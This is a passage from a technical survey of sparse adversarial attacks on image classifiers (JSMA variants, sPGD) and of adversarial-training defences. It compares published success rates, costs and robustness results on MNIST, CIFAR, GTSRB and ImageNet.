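Wiyatno and Xu compared the attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. They attacked every correctly labelled test image, with no limit on the number of changes, and every attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. The table gives the average number of features changed by the versions that use probabilities, with a step size of 1.

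| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, brightening, easiest target | 16.9 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| JSMA, darkening, easiest target | 18.5 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| NT-JSMA, brightening | 17.6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| NT-JSMA, darkening | 19.7 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| M-JSMA | 14.9 | 18.7 | 17.4 |

The targeted figures are for each image's easiest target, which an attacker can find only by trying all nine. NT-JSMA came within 0.7 to 3 features of those figures in a single run. M-JSMA did better than NT-JSMA on MNIST, but on the other two datasets it did only about as well as the brightening version, so its extra search gained almost nothing there.

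A 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues repeats the NT-JSMA and M-JSMA figures but gives much higher ones for targeted brightening: 34.8 on MNIST, 93.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 34.7 on CIFAR-10. It says these are for the easiest target and concludes that the non-targeted attacks are faster than the fastest targeted ones. However, the 2018 and 2019 figures for targeted brightening can't both be for the easiest target. On MNIST, the 2018 figure of 16.9 agrees with the 17 that Carlini and Wagner measured for the easiest target, while the review's 34.8 is close to the 32 pixels that Papernot and colleagues reported over all nine targets. The review's targeted figures are probably averages over targets, so the 2018 table is safer to use.

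When computed on logits, the non-targeted attack changes clearly fewer features than the targeted one. In a second set of networks, which also had no effective defence, brightening with NT-JSMA changed 20.0 features on MNIST and 22.6 on CIFAR-10. The logit form of JSMA changed 52.0 and 42.2, even for the easiest target. This is probably because JSMA's unweighted score does not single out the true class, which the target has to overtake, while NT-JSMA lowers that class's logit directly.

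Wiyatno and Xu also tried steps of 0.1 and limited the change to each feature to 0.5. The changes became fainter but spread over more features. M-JSMA had the smallest average L2 distance on all three datasets, though on Fashion-MNIST it only narrowly beat targeted brightening (0.60 versus 0.61). The limit reduced success most for attacks that darken features. On MNIST, NT-JSMA's success rate fell to 54.2% when it could only darken, while M-JSMA still succeeded 98.2% of the time. They did not test M-JSMA without its history vector, so the vector's contribution is unknown.

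### The test on traffic signs

Combey and colleagues ran the non-targeted attacks on an undefended GTSRB classifier that labels 95.83% of test images correctly. They used the first 1,000 test images and the same limit of 56 rounds as on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they also ran a non-targeted form of the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean features changed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
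| NT-JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| NT-WJSMA | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| NT-TJSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| M-JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| M-WJSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

All six success rates fit 960 attempts, not 1,000, presumably because the researchers skipped about 40 images that the network already mislabelled. Assuming 960 attempts, NT-JSMA failed on 83 images, NT-TJSMA on 30, M-JSMA on 15 and M-WJSMA on 6. The weights helped both families, but M-WJSMA succeeded on only nine more images than M-JSMA.

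NT-JSMA took about 5.5 times as long as NT-TJSMA, and the difference in method probably explains only a small part of that. If every failed attempt used all 56 rounds, NT-JSMA needed about 13,700 rounds and NT-TJSMA about 9,100, a ratio of only 1.5. NT-JSMA also took more than three times as long per round, although the scores differ only by a few multiplications. M-JSMA and M-WJSMA differ in the same way but took about the same time per round, so the rest of NT-JSMA's extra time probably comes from the code.

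The maximal attacks had higher success rates but took longer. A round of M-WJSMA took about 11 times as long as a round of NT-WJSMA because it scores 43 classes in two directions. The Carlini-Wagner attack again changed the fewest features, about two fewer than M-WJSMA, but it ran for three days, compared with an hour and three quarters for M-WJSMA and 11 minutes for NT-TJSMA.

### How the cost grows with the number of classes

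A non-targeted attack doesn't need a separate run for each target class, but each run can still take more computation as classes are added. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that the computation needed for a full Jacobian grows with the number of features times the number of classes, and that most researchers overlook this.

In *FastJSMA*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. When allowed to change eight pixels, NT-JSMA succeeded on about 44% of images in both datasets, but its time per image rose from 11.8 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 to 61.2 on CIFAR-100. WJSMA succeeded on 51.6% and 49.8% of images, respectively, and slowed almost as much. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger images, both attacks ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

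FastJSMA replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients. One mainly lowers the current class's score, and the other lowers it while raising the scores of all the other classes. The attack also tries a few of the most likely wrong classes in turn, adding an extra push toward each. On CIFAR-10, it matched NT-JSMA's success rate while taking 2.9% as long, and on ImageNet it succeeded on 54.9% of images with 196 pixels changed. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the first gradient alone succeeded on 35.8% of images and the second alone on 30.7%, compared with 44.0% for both together. Lowering the current class's score therefore seems to contribute more than raising the others, which supports the idea behind NT-JSMA.

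### What each form tells a defender

Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger, partly because they define strength differently. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful, since an attacker who can force any chosen label can also force an error. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) measures strength by the drop in accuracy and finds targeted attacks much weaker. None of its targeted attacks lowered an undefended MNIST classifier's accuracy by as much as 3%. The small drop is surprising, since every successful targeted attack also causes an error, and it may depend on the attack settings. Untargeted attacks suit a defender who measures robust accuracy, because any wrong label lowers it.

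Current sparse evaluations, such as the one in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, count any wrong label as a success. The result always depends on the budget, meaning the number of changes allowed. When Combey and colleagues removed that limit, NT-TJSMA succeeded every time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so it is more useful to test whether an attack succeeds within a given number of changes.

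A targeted test takes more computation but shows which misclassifications are easy to cause. For the traffic signs in GTSRB, a defender can learn how often an attack makes the classifier mistake a stop sign for each of the other 42 signs, and some of those errors are far more dangerous than others. A non-targeted attack finds only the first wrong label it reaches, which may be harmless. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes in ImageNet, similar dog breeds that a non-targeted attack can easily swap.

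Over many images, though, those first wrong labels form a pattern. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) found that targeted and non-targeted attacks both exposed vulnerable pairs of classes, such as dog and cat. A defender with many classes can therefore run a non-targeted attack on every image first, then use targeted attacks only for dangerous confusions and for images the first attack failed to fool. A targeted attack may still fool some of those images, since JSMA aimed at the easiest target class often needs slightly fewer changes than NT-JSMA.

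## Training on a fixed set of saliency-map examples

Every successful attack produces an image that the classifier gets wrong and whose correct label the defender already knows. The simplest way to use these images is to add them to the training set and train again. This is fixed augmentation: the defender makes the adversarial examples once, before training the new model, and does not change them afterwards. The full procedure has five steps:

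1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Attack it and keep the examples that succeed.
3. Label each example with the class of the image it came from. If the classifier now reads a 4 as a 9, the altered image still goes into the set as a 4.
4. Train a new model on the original images and the examples together.
5. Attack the new model afresh, using its own Jacobian.

JSMA and its variants are fast enough for the second step. At the speeds Combey and colleagues measured on MNIST, 20,000 TJSMA attempts would take about 1.7 hours one at a time and less than ten minutes in batches.

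A defender who makes the altered images already knows their correct labels, but one who collects them from elsewhere has to infer the labels. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, give each altered image the label of the clean images closest to it in L2 distance. This works for attacks that keep the L2 distance small. It may work less well for saliency-map attacks, which can cause a large L2 change by altering only a few pixels.

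### Old examples and fresh attacks

The fifth step, attacking the new model, is easy to skip because the defender already has a set of adversarial examples to run through it. Thakur and colleagues did both and got very different results. They first attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with DeepFool, a non-targeted attack that looks for the smallest L2 change, and it succeeded 99% of the time. They then added 50,000 altered images to the 50,000 originals and trained again. The new classifier correctly labelled 90.13% of the altered test images and 92.02% of the clean ones, but DeepFool still succeeded 99% of the time when they ran it on the new classifier.

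The same thing happened with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, and with both attacks on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The researchers attribute this to the fresh attack using the derivatives of the retrained network. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) similarly reports that retraining dealt with about 90% of the known examples, but that new ones were still easy to make.

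The 99% figure doesn't rule out that the network became harder to fool, though. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack normally look for the smallest change that works, without a fixed limit on its size, so they can succeed just as often on a more resistant network by making larger changes. A test that limits how many input features an attack may change can detect this improvement.

Retraining did help against another attack in the same study, which adds a single fixed pattern to every image. The attack fooled the original CIFAR-10 classifier 82% of the time, but only 13% after retraining on 50,000 altered images and 26% after retraining on 9,000. A network can learn to ignore a pattern that never changes, but JSMA chooses its pixels separately for each image, so a defender shouldn't expect the same result against it.

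### The 2015 trial

Papernot and colleagues tried fixed augmentation in the paper that introduced JSMA. They added 18,000 adversarial examples to the MNIST training set, making up just under a quarter of the new set, and trained a new copy of their network on it. They then used JSMA to generate 9,000 new examples against this network. The attack's success rate fell by 7.2%, and the average distortion (the share of pixels changed) rose by 37.5%.

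The original network's success rate was 97.10%, so the new rate must have been about 90%, whether the 7.2% drop is absolute or relative. JSMA's failure rate therefore rose from about one attempt in 34 to about one in ten. If the rise in distortion applies to the 4.02% average for successful examples, the attack now had to change about 43 pixels on average instead of 32.

The paper calls this analysis preliminary and describes it in only a few sentences. It doesn't report the new network's accuracy on ordinary digits, so a reader can't tell whether the improvement came with lower accuracy on them.

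### Three attacks and three training sets

Combey and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment in 2020, again on MNIST. They made 20,000 adversarial examples, 2,000 per class, with each of JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA. Each example stayed within the 14.5% budget. They added each set separately to the original 60,000 images and trained one new network on each of the three augmented sets.

They then ran all three attacks on every new network, trying to get each correctly labelled test image misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. This made almost 90,000 attempts per attack on each network. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of features changed in successful attempts in brackets. The first row repeats the results for the undefended network.

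| Training set | Attacked with JSMA | Attacked with WJSMA | Attacked with TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST only | 87.34% (44.63) | 96.98% (38.10) | 98.68% (35.50) |
| MNIST and JSMA examples | 77.94% (54.48) | 84.79% (52.66) | 85.08% (52.83) |
| MNIST and WJSMA examples | 77.61% (56.29) | 90.05% (52.72) | 92.01% (52.18) |
| MNIST and TJSMA examples | 76.42% (54.26) | 86.18% (54.20) | 87.36% (54.49) |

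All nine success rates fell and all nine averages rose. The new networks were still easy to fool, since every combination worked in more than three quarters of attempts.

The defence lowered test accuracy only slightly, from 99.49% to roughly 99.3%, according to Combey and colleagues. The loss appears even smaller for two of the networks in the counts of correctly labelled test images, which are 9,940 for the JSMA-trained network and 9,936 for the WJSMA-trained one, against 9,949 for the undefended network. The count for the TJSMA-trained network, 9,991, is probably a misprint, although it appears in both the preprint and the journal version. It would mean an accuracy of 99.91%, which is well above the undefended network's and doesn't fit the stated 99.3%.

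### How large was the improvement?

Combey and colleagues summarise the result as a drop of about 8 percentage points in success rates. Their own table shows a larger one. These are the falls from the undefended network, in percentage points:

| Added examples | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 9.40 | 12.19 | 13.60 | 11.7 |
| WJSMA | 9.73 | 6.93 | 6.67 | 7.8 |
| TJSMA | 10.92 | 10.80 | 11.32 | 11.0 |

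The average of all nine is 10.2 points. Only the WJSMA-trained network comes out near 8.

The paper also reports that the number of iterations rose by about 26%. Each iteration changes two features, so the number of changed features should rise by roughly the same proportion, but the average rose by about 37%, from 39.4 to 53.8. The researchers may have divided the difference by the new average instead of the old one, which would give about 27%.

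Even 37% probably understates how much harder the attack became, because the averages leave out failed attempts, which were more common after retraining. If every failed attempt had used the full budget of 112 features, TJSMA would have changed an average of 36.5 features per attempt on the undefended network and 61.8 on the TJSMA-trained one, a rise of 69%.

TJSMA failed about once in 76 attempts on the undefended network, once in eight on the TJSMA-trained network and once in seven on the JSMA-trained one. This is a real improvement for a defender, though the attack still succeeds most of the time.

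A bigger problem with the size of the effect is that undefended networks also differ from each other. JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time against the second undefended network that Combey and colleagues trained, 9.4 points more than against the first. The gap between the first undefended network and the JSMA-trained network was the same size, so on the JSMA column alone, the apparent benefit could have come from ordinary variation between networks.

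The other two columns are more convincing. WJSMA succeeded at least 96.98% of the time on both undefended networks and at most 90.05% on the retrained ones. For TJSMA, the corresponding figures are 98.68% and 92.01%. The added examples probably helped, but the experiment would need several networks per training set to show by how much. Training another network on digits with random white pixels would test whether the saliency map matters. If that network resisted the attacks equally well, the saliency map would have contributed nothing beyond exposing the network to stray white pixels.

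### Which examples make the best training set?

Combey and colleagues write that, from the defender's point of view, the networks trained on WJSMA and TJSMA examples perform best. In the next sentence, they write that the JSMA-trained network has the lowest success rates and that the TJSMA-trained one is more robust when measured by the number of features changed. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the table gives little support to the first.

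WJSMA and TJSMA succeeded least often against the JSMA-trained network. Its average success rate over the three attacks was also the lowest, at 82.6%, compared with 83.3% for the TJSMA-trained network and 86.6% for the WJSMA-trained one. JSMA succeeded least often against the TJSMA-trained network, but its success rate was only 1.5 points lower than against the JSMA-trained one.

An attacker who knows the network can choose the attack that works best, so the highest figure in each row matters more than the average. That figure is 85.08% for the JSMA-trained network, 87.36% for the TJSMA-trained one and 92.01% for the WJSMA-trained one. By this measure, the original JSMA produced the best training set and WJSMA the worst.

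The feature counts slightly favour the TJSMA-trained network, which averages 54.3 features over the three attacks, compared with 53.7 and 53.3 for the others. A difference of at most one feature out of 784 is a weak reason to choose a training set, particularly as each average covers a different group of successful attempts.

JSMA is the weaker attack, but its examples made the better training set. TJSMA's examples worked almost as well, even though TJSMA changes the fewest features of the three attacks and JSMA changes the most. This is evidence against the explanation that JSMA's examples work better because they teach the network to withstand larger changes. The ranking could easily change if someone repeated the experiment, because only one network was trained on each set.

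### Training on one attack and facing another

Within the JSMA family, there is no sign that matching the training set to the attack helped. Of the three retrained networks, the JSMA-trained one was the easiest to fool with JSMA, and the WJSMA-trained one was the easiest to fool with WJSMA. The TJSMA-trained network ranked second of the three against TJSMA. The differences in the JSMA column are small.

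This makes some sense, because the three attacks differ only in how they rank pairs of pixels. They therefore produce similar images, so training on one is effectively training on all three.

Training on the same attack used in testing matters more when the attacks have less in common. *Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound* (2020) compares copies of a classifier after further training on examples from JSMA, DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every feature by the same small amount in a single step. Of these copies, the one trained on JSMA images did best against JSMA, and the one trained on DeepFool images did best against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

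*CARE* (2024), a study of classifiers for security data, found a similar gap on a network traffic dataset. Training on FGSM examples gave a 98% defence rate against every attack tested except JSMA.

Training a classifier on examples from one attack can leave it vulnerable to another. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five detectors of faked images after training them on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit. PGD then succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, but the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simpler gradient-based attack, succeeded between 7% and 43% of the time, depending on the detector. When the detectors were trained on FGSM examples instead, they resisted FGSM, but PGD succeeded up to 72% of the time.

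The good transfer between JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA is weak evidence of how well the retrained networks would resist other sparse attacks. Combey and colleagues only brightened pixels, in both training and testing. They didn't test the retrained networks with an attack that darkens pixels, or with the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, which usually needs to change far fewer pixels.

### Why the gain is small

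Fixed examples are built from the weaknesses the network had before adversarial training. JSMA chooses pixels using the original network's derivatives and stops when that network changes its label, so each example lies just beyond its boundary between two classes. Training moves the boundary and produces a network with different derivatives and weak points.

As a simplified example, suppose the old network's logit for the true class is 2 points above the nearest rival's. Turning pixel a white reduces this lead by 3 points, while turning pixel b or c white reduces it by 1 point. An attack that changes one pixel at a time picks pixel a and succeeds immediately. The defender adds the altered image to the training set with its correct label.

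In the new network, changing pixel a might reduce the lead by only 0.5 points. But the training set contains no copy of the image with b and c turned white, so training doesn't directly reduce the network's reliance on them. If changing each of them now reduces the lead by 1.5 points, the attacker can change both and succeed again. The attack needs two changes instead of one, so it fails if the budget allows only one. Both MNIST trials show this pattern on a larger scale. Successful attacks needed more changes, and somewhat more attacks failed.

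Adding many more examples wouldn't necessarily solve this. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32 pixels out of 784. Most of these choices wouldn't fool any network, but 20,000 examples can cover only a tiny share of those that might.

The new networks almost certainly learned the examples they saw. Combey and colleagues report about 99.9% accuracy on the training set. If this refers to the augmented set of 80,000 images, the networks made only about 80 mistakes on it. Even if all 80 were on adversarial examples, the networks labelled more than 99% of those examples correctly. Fresh attacks still succeeded between 76% and 92% of the time. The networks became a little more robust in general, but much less than their accuracy on the adversarial training examples would suggest.

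In another setting, fixed augmentation made a network much easier to fool. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained small networks on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They attacked the networks with PGD, which could change six numerical columns such as age and capital gains. At the largest attack budget, PGD overturned 18.6% of the undefended network's correct predictions. That figure rose to 93.6% after training on a fixed set of examples from a frozen model, but fell to 3.3% after training with fresh attacks throughout. Fixed examples also raised the figure for logistic regression, a simpler model, from 14.3% to 46.8%.

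The small network's accuracy on unaltered records did not reveal this. Its balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, was 78.6% when trained with the fixed examples and 78.3% without them.

One possible reason is that the fixed examples revealed the correct label. Most people in the census data have no capital gains, so a small shift in that column stands out, and its direction may show which label the attack was designed to avoid. A network could learn to infer the correct label from the shift, and a new attack would then only have to shift the column the other way. This is a guess, and PGD on census records differs greatly from JSMA on digits, where all nine success rates fell. Still, the census result means a defender can't assume fixed augmentation is harmless because the network remains accurate on clean data.

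### What the 2020 test left out

Combey and colleagues tested their defence only against targeted, white-box attacks on MNIST. They also ran non-targeted and black-box attacks, but only on undefended classifiers, and they attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier without retraining it.

A non-targeted test could give a less favourable result. The targeted success rate can fall by ten points even if every image can still be changed to get at least one wrong label, and a non-targeted attack would then still succeed on every image. Suitable attacks existed, since Wiyatno and Xu had published NT-JSMA and M-JSMA two years earlier. No later study appears to have trained a network on examples from these attacks and then generated new attacks against the trained network.

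A black-box test might give a more favourable result than a white-box test. An attacker who can't compute the retrained network's Jacobian has to make examples on another model, much as the defender did when making the training set. In the experiments of Thakur and colleagues, the retrained networks classified examples made on the old network almost as accurately as clean images. Fixed augmentation might therefore help most against attackers who rely on a substitute model. The 2020 experiment didn't test this, however, and examples made on a substitute that imitates the retrained network would probably be more dangerous than examples made on the old one.

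Results on MNIST may also overstate how well the defence works. White specks on a black background are easy to tell apart from a pen stroke, so a network can learn to discount them. This may be harder in a colour photograph, where a bright pixel could be part of the scene.

Later studies that train on JSMA examples don't always test the resulting models against a new saliency-map attack. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, added 112,480 JSMA examples to 410,400 normal records from a water-treatment testbed. The models trained on this data detected recorded attacks on the testbed with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had made the JSMA examples by altering data from those same recordings, so the test shows mainly that the models could recognise attacks similar to those used to make their training examples.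 It doesn't show how well they would detect a new saliency-map attack.

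## Training against a new sparse attack at every step

Fixed augmentation helps little because the examples stay the same while the model changes. The defender can instead attack the model throughout training. For each small batch, the defender alters the images to fool the model at its current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. If the model stops relying on one pixel and starts relying on two others, the next attack can change those two.

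This is a min-max problem. With w for the weights, N training images and a sparse budget of k pixels, the defender looks for

min over w of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of ℓ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

where each δᵢ changes at most k pixels and keeps every value between 0 and 1. The loss ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class yᵢ. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The inner step finds the change that raises the loss most for the current model, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

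Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a real network. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them, before choosing any colours. The defender therefore needs an approximate attack that is fast, because training runs it on every batch.

### Why not JSMA?

JSMA is too slow to run at every training step. Training for 100 passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images requires five million attacks. Combey and colleagues measured about 2.8 seconds per TJSMA attempt on CIFAR-10, even in batches, so all five million would take about 160 days. Better code and newer hardware would help, but the attack would still include the pair search.

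The probability form of JSMA avoids that search, but like the rest of the family, it never revises a choice, so changes that have become useless still use up part of the budget. This is a minor waste for an attacker, but in training it also weakens the example the model learns from.

The attack that Zhong and Liu designed for the inner step, sPGD, can change its mind about both the pixels and their colours. It splits the change into two parts:

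δ = m · p

Here p holds a proposed change for every colour component in the image, and m is a mask with one entry per pixel, equal to 1 for the k chosen pixels and 0 for the rest. Behind the mask is a list of scores s, also one per pixel, and the k highest scores decide which pixels are in. Each step goes as follows:

1. Apply the proposed changes to the k chosen pixels, and compute the loss and its gradient.
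2. Move each proposed change by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, without letting any colour value leave the range from 0 to 1.
3. Move the scores in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Choose the k highest-scoring pixels again.

Suppose k is 1 and two pixels have scores of 0.4 and 0.3. The attack selects the first pixel. If the next update moves the scores to 0.35 and 0.45, the attack selects the second pixel instead, and the first returns to its original colour.

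The third step needs a trick, because choosing the top k has no useful derivative. A small change in a score usually leaves the choice as it was. sPGD therefore computes the gradient as if the mask were a smooth function of the scores, the sigmoid σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

∂ℓ/∂s ≈ σ′(s) · p · ∂ℓ/∂δ

added up over the pixel's three colours. The sigmoid keeps the scores in the same order, so it affects how fast they move but not which pixels win at any moment.

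sPGD can update p in two ways. One changes only the pixels currently in the mask, to refine their colours. The other changes every pixel, so that a pixel that enters the mask later already has a suitable colour. In training, sPGD picks one of the two at random for each batch. If the attack is failing and the mask has stopped changing, sPGD also draws new random scores.

Zhong and Liu measured what each part of the attack contributes by testing it on a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. With 20 pixels, a simpler sparse attack called PGD₀ left the model with 49.4% robust accuracy. Splitting the change into m and p weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding the random restarts lowered it to 18.1%. So the split helps only when the attack has a good way to search over masks.

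Each attack step needs the gradient of a single loss, whereas JSMA on logits needs a Jacobian with a row for every class. Twenty attack steps are enough for training.

### sAT and sTRADES

Zhong and Liu used sPGD in two kinds of adversarial training. The first, sAT, minimises the cross-entropy on the attacked image x* and nothing else:

ℓ(sAT) = CE(F(x*), y)

The second, sTRADES, follows an earlier defence called TRADES. It minimises the cross-entropy on the original image, plus a penalty if the attack moves the model's probabilities:

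ℓ(sTRADES) = CE(F(x), y) + λ · KL(F(x), F(x*))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σⱼ Fⱼ(x) log(Fⱼ(x)/Fⱼ(x*)), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The weight λ is usually 6.

If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one, the sAT loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. For sTRADES, the first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, which the weight raises to 1.36, for a total of about 1.46. The model still labels the attacked image correctly, but nearly all of the sTRADES loss comes from the shift in probabilities. sTRADES also trains on the original images, so it should lose less clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) than sAT.

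Both methods train with a larger budget than the one in the test. Zhong and Liu tried several training budgets for sTRADES on CIFAR-10, always testing with 20 pixels:

| Training budget (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

The best training budget was six times the test budget, or nearly 12% of the image. A larger budget probably helps because a 20-step attack often picks the wrong pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports that when the training budget was larger, the training attack chose more of the same pixels as a much stronger attack.

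That stronger attack is sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), an ensemble that runs both forms of sPGD and then a random search called Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 steps. The next table gives the results under sAA. The network is ResNet-34 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the smaller PreAct ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

| Data | Pixels in training / test | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
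|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 120 / 20 | sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| | | sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| CIFAR-100 | 60 / 10 | sAT | 67.0% | 41.6% | 4 h 27 min |
| | | sTRADES | 70.9% | 50.2% | 5 h 10 min |
| GTSRB, 32×32 | 72 / 12 | sAT | 98.4% | 43.2% | 1 h 3 min |
| | | sTRADES | 97.8% | 67.4% | 1 h 6 min |
| ImageNet-100 | 1,200 / 200 | sAT | 86.2% | 61.2% | 325 h |
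| | | sTRADES | 84.8% | 75.8% | 359 h |

An undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has 93.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy against attacks that change up to 20 pixels. Training with sTRADES lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points but raises robust accuracy to more than 60%. This is a far larger gain than anyone has achieved with a fixed set of saliency-map examples, although the tests differ too much to compare the numbers directly.

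sTRADES beats sAT on robust accuracy in all four rows, by 9 to 26 points. On the two CIFAR sets it also has better clean accuracy. On GTSRB and ImageNet-100 it has slightly less, but those tests used only 500 images, so a gap of a point or so means little. For the same reason one shouldn't read much into sAT's 86.2% on ImageNet-100, which is higher than the undefended model's 83.0%.

The GTSRB figure depends heavily on image size. sAT with a ResNet-34 had 85.4% robust accuracy against 600 altered pixels on 224×224 images, but sAT had only 43.2% against 12 altered pixels on 32×32 images. Both budgets are about 1.2% of the image. Zhong and colleagues point out that Sparse-RS has far fewer combinations to search in a small image, which made it much more successful. The networks also differed, but at least part of the 85.4% is probably due to the attack running out of time before it found pixel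 changes that worked.

These results also took careful tuning. With sTRADES on CIFAR-10, always using the masked update of p gave 41.5% robust accuracy, always updating every pixel gave 39.4%, and choosing between the two at random gave 61.7%. Waiting 3 steps instead of 10 before redrawing the scores lowered robust accuracy by 10 points. Zhong and Liu describe sAT as relatively unstable in training, so a defender who copies the method with slightly different settings may get a much weaker model. The CIFAR-10 models have at least been tested again, in November 2026, by *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

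### Why one step is not enough

The 20 attack steps take up most of the training time. Training with only one step is faster and can work for L∞ attacks, but it fails badly for sparse attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels, it lowers the robust accuracy of sAT from 36.2% to 0.0% and that of sTRADES from 61.7% to 31.0%.

In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, the model learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but not stronger ones. Zhong and colleagues examined a model trained with one-step sAT and a budget of 20 pixels. It labelled 77.5% of clean test images correctly and 90.4% of the images altered by the one-step attack, so the attack raised its accuracy. The attack uses the correct label to choose its pixels, so those pixels may have revealed the label to the model, as the fixed examples may have done in the census experiment.

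With L∞ and L2 attacks, catastrophic overfitting comes from changes of the wrong size, and a smaller version of the same change will often fool the model. Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step sparse changes, and the model's accuracy against them never fell below 69.1%, even though sAA fooled it on every image. The one-step attack also chose almost entirely different pixels from sAA. The problem with sparse attacks is therefore the location of the changes, so remedies designed to correct their size don't help. Two of these, GradAlign and ATTA, still ended at 0.0% robust accuracy.

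There is a second problem, in the outer step. Training works by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and this goes smoothly only if the gradient changes gradually. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound of this form for two nearby sets of weights, w₁ and w₂:

‖∇ℓ(w₁) − ∇ℓ(w₂)‖ ≤ A · ‖w₁ − w₂‖ + B · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C

A, B and C are constants of the network, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst changes for each set of weights. The first term shrinks as the weights get closer, but the second may not, because a tiny update to the weights can make an entirely different set of pixels the worst one.

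When an attack may change 120 pixels, or 360 colour components, two permitted changes can be 26.8 apart in L2 distance, compared with about 3.5 for the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 and 1 for the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A bound shows only that the gradient may jump, but the measurements also suggest that it does. When the attack could change a single pixel, the gradients from a one-step attack and a 10,000-step attack differed by 15.8 on average. For L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, the differences were all below 0.001. Each figure comes from a different model, but that probably doesn't explain a factor of more than 10,000.

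Even 20-step sAT suffers catastrophic overfitting without its rule of ending the attack on an image as soon as the model mislabels it.

### Smoothing the loss

The 2025 method makes the loss less jagged instead of making the attack stronger. It has three ingredients on top of a one-step attack.

The first ingredient is the sTRADES loss, which mixes clean and attacked images. The second is self-adaptive training, which softens the labels. Halfway through training, the target for each image changes from 100% for the correct class to a running average of 90% of the old target plus 10% of the model's current probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, the target for "cat" moves from 1 to 0.96. The third is random noise added to some extra pixels before the attack begins, which may compensate for the attack's poor choice of pixels.

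The table shows the robust accuracy of PreAct ResNet-18 after one-step training on CIFAR-10, tested against sAA at 20 pixels. The "simple mix" is a weighted average of the ordinary losses on clean and attacked images.

| Loss | Alone | With noise | With soft labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Simple mix | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |

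Soft labels produce most of the improvement in robustness. Mixing in clean images barely helps on its own, and sTRADES probably does better than the simple mix because it already uses a kind of soft label, with the model's probabilities on the clean image as the target for the attacked one. But the soft labels have to come from the model's own predictions. Ordinary label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others, left robust accuracy at 0.0%.

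The full combination, which Zhong and colleagues call Fast-LS-ℓ₀, trains in 50 minutes, while plain 20-step sTRADES takes five and a half hours. Their robust accuracy is similar, at 63.0% for Fast-LS-ℓ₀ and 61.7% for sTRADES, but Fast-LS-ℓ₀ has a clean accuracy of only 82.5%, compared with 89.8% for sTRADES. A defender who expects few attacks might well prefer sTRADES despite the longer training.

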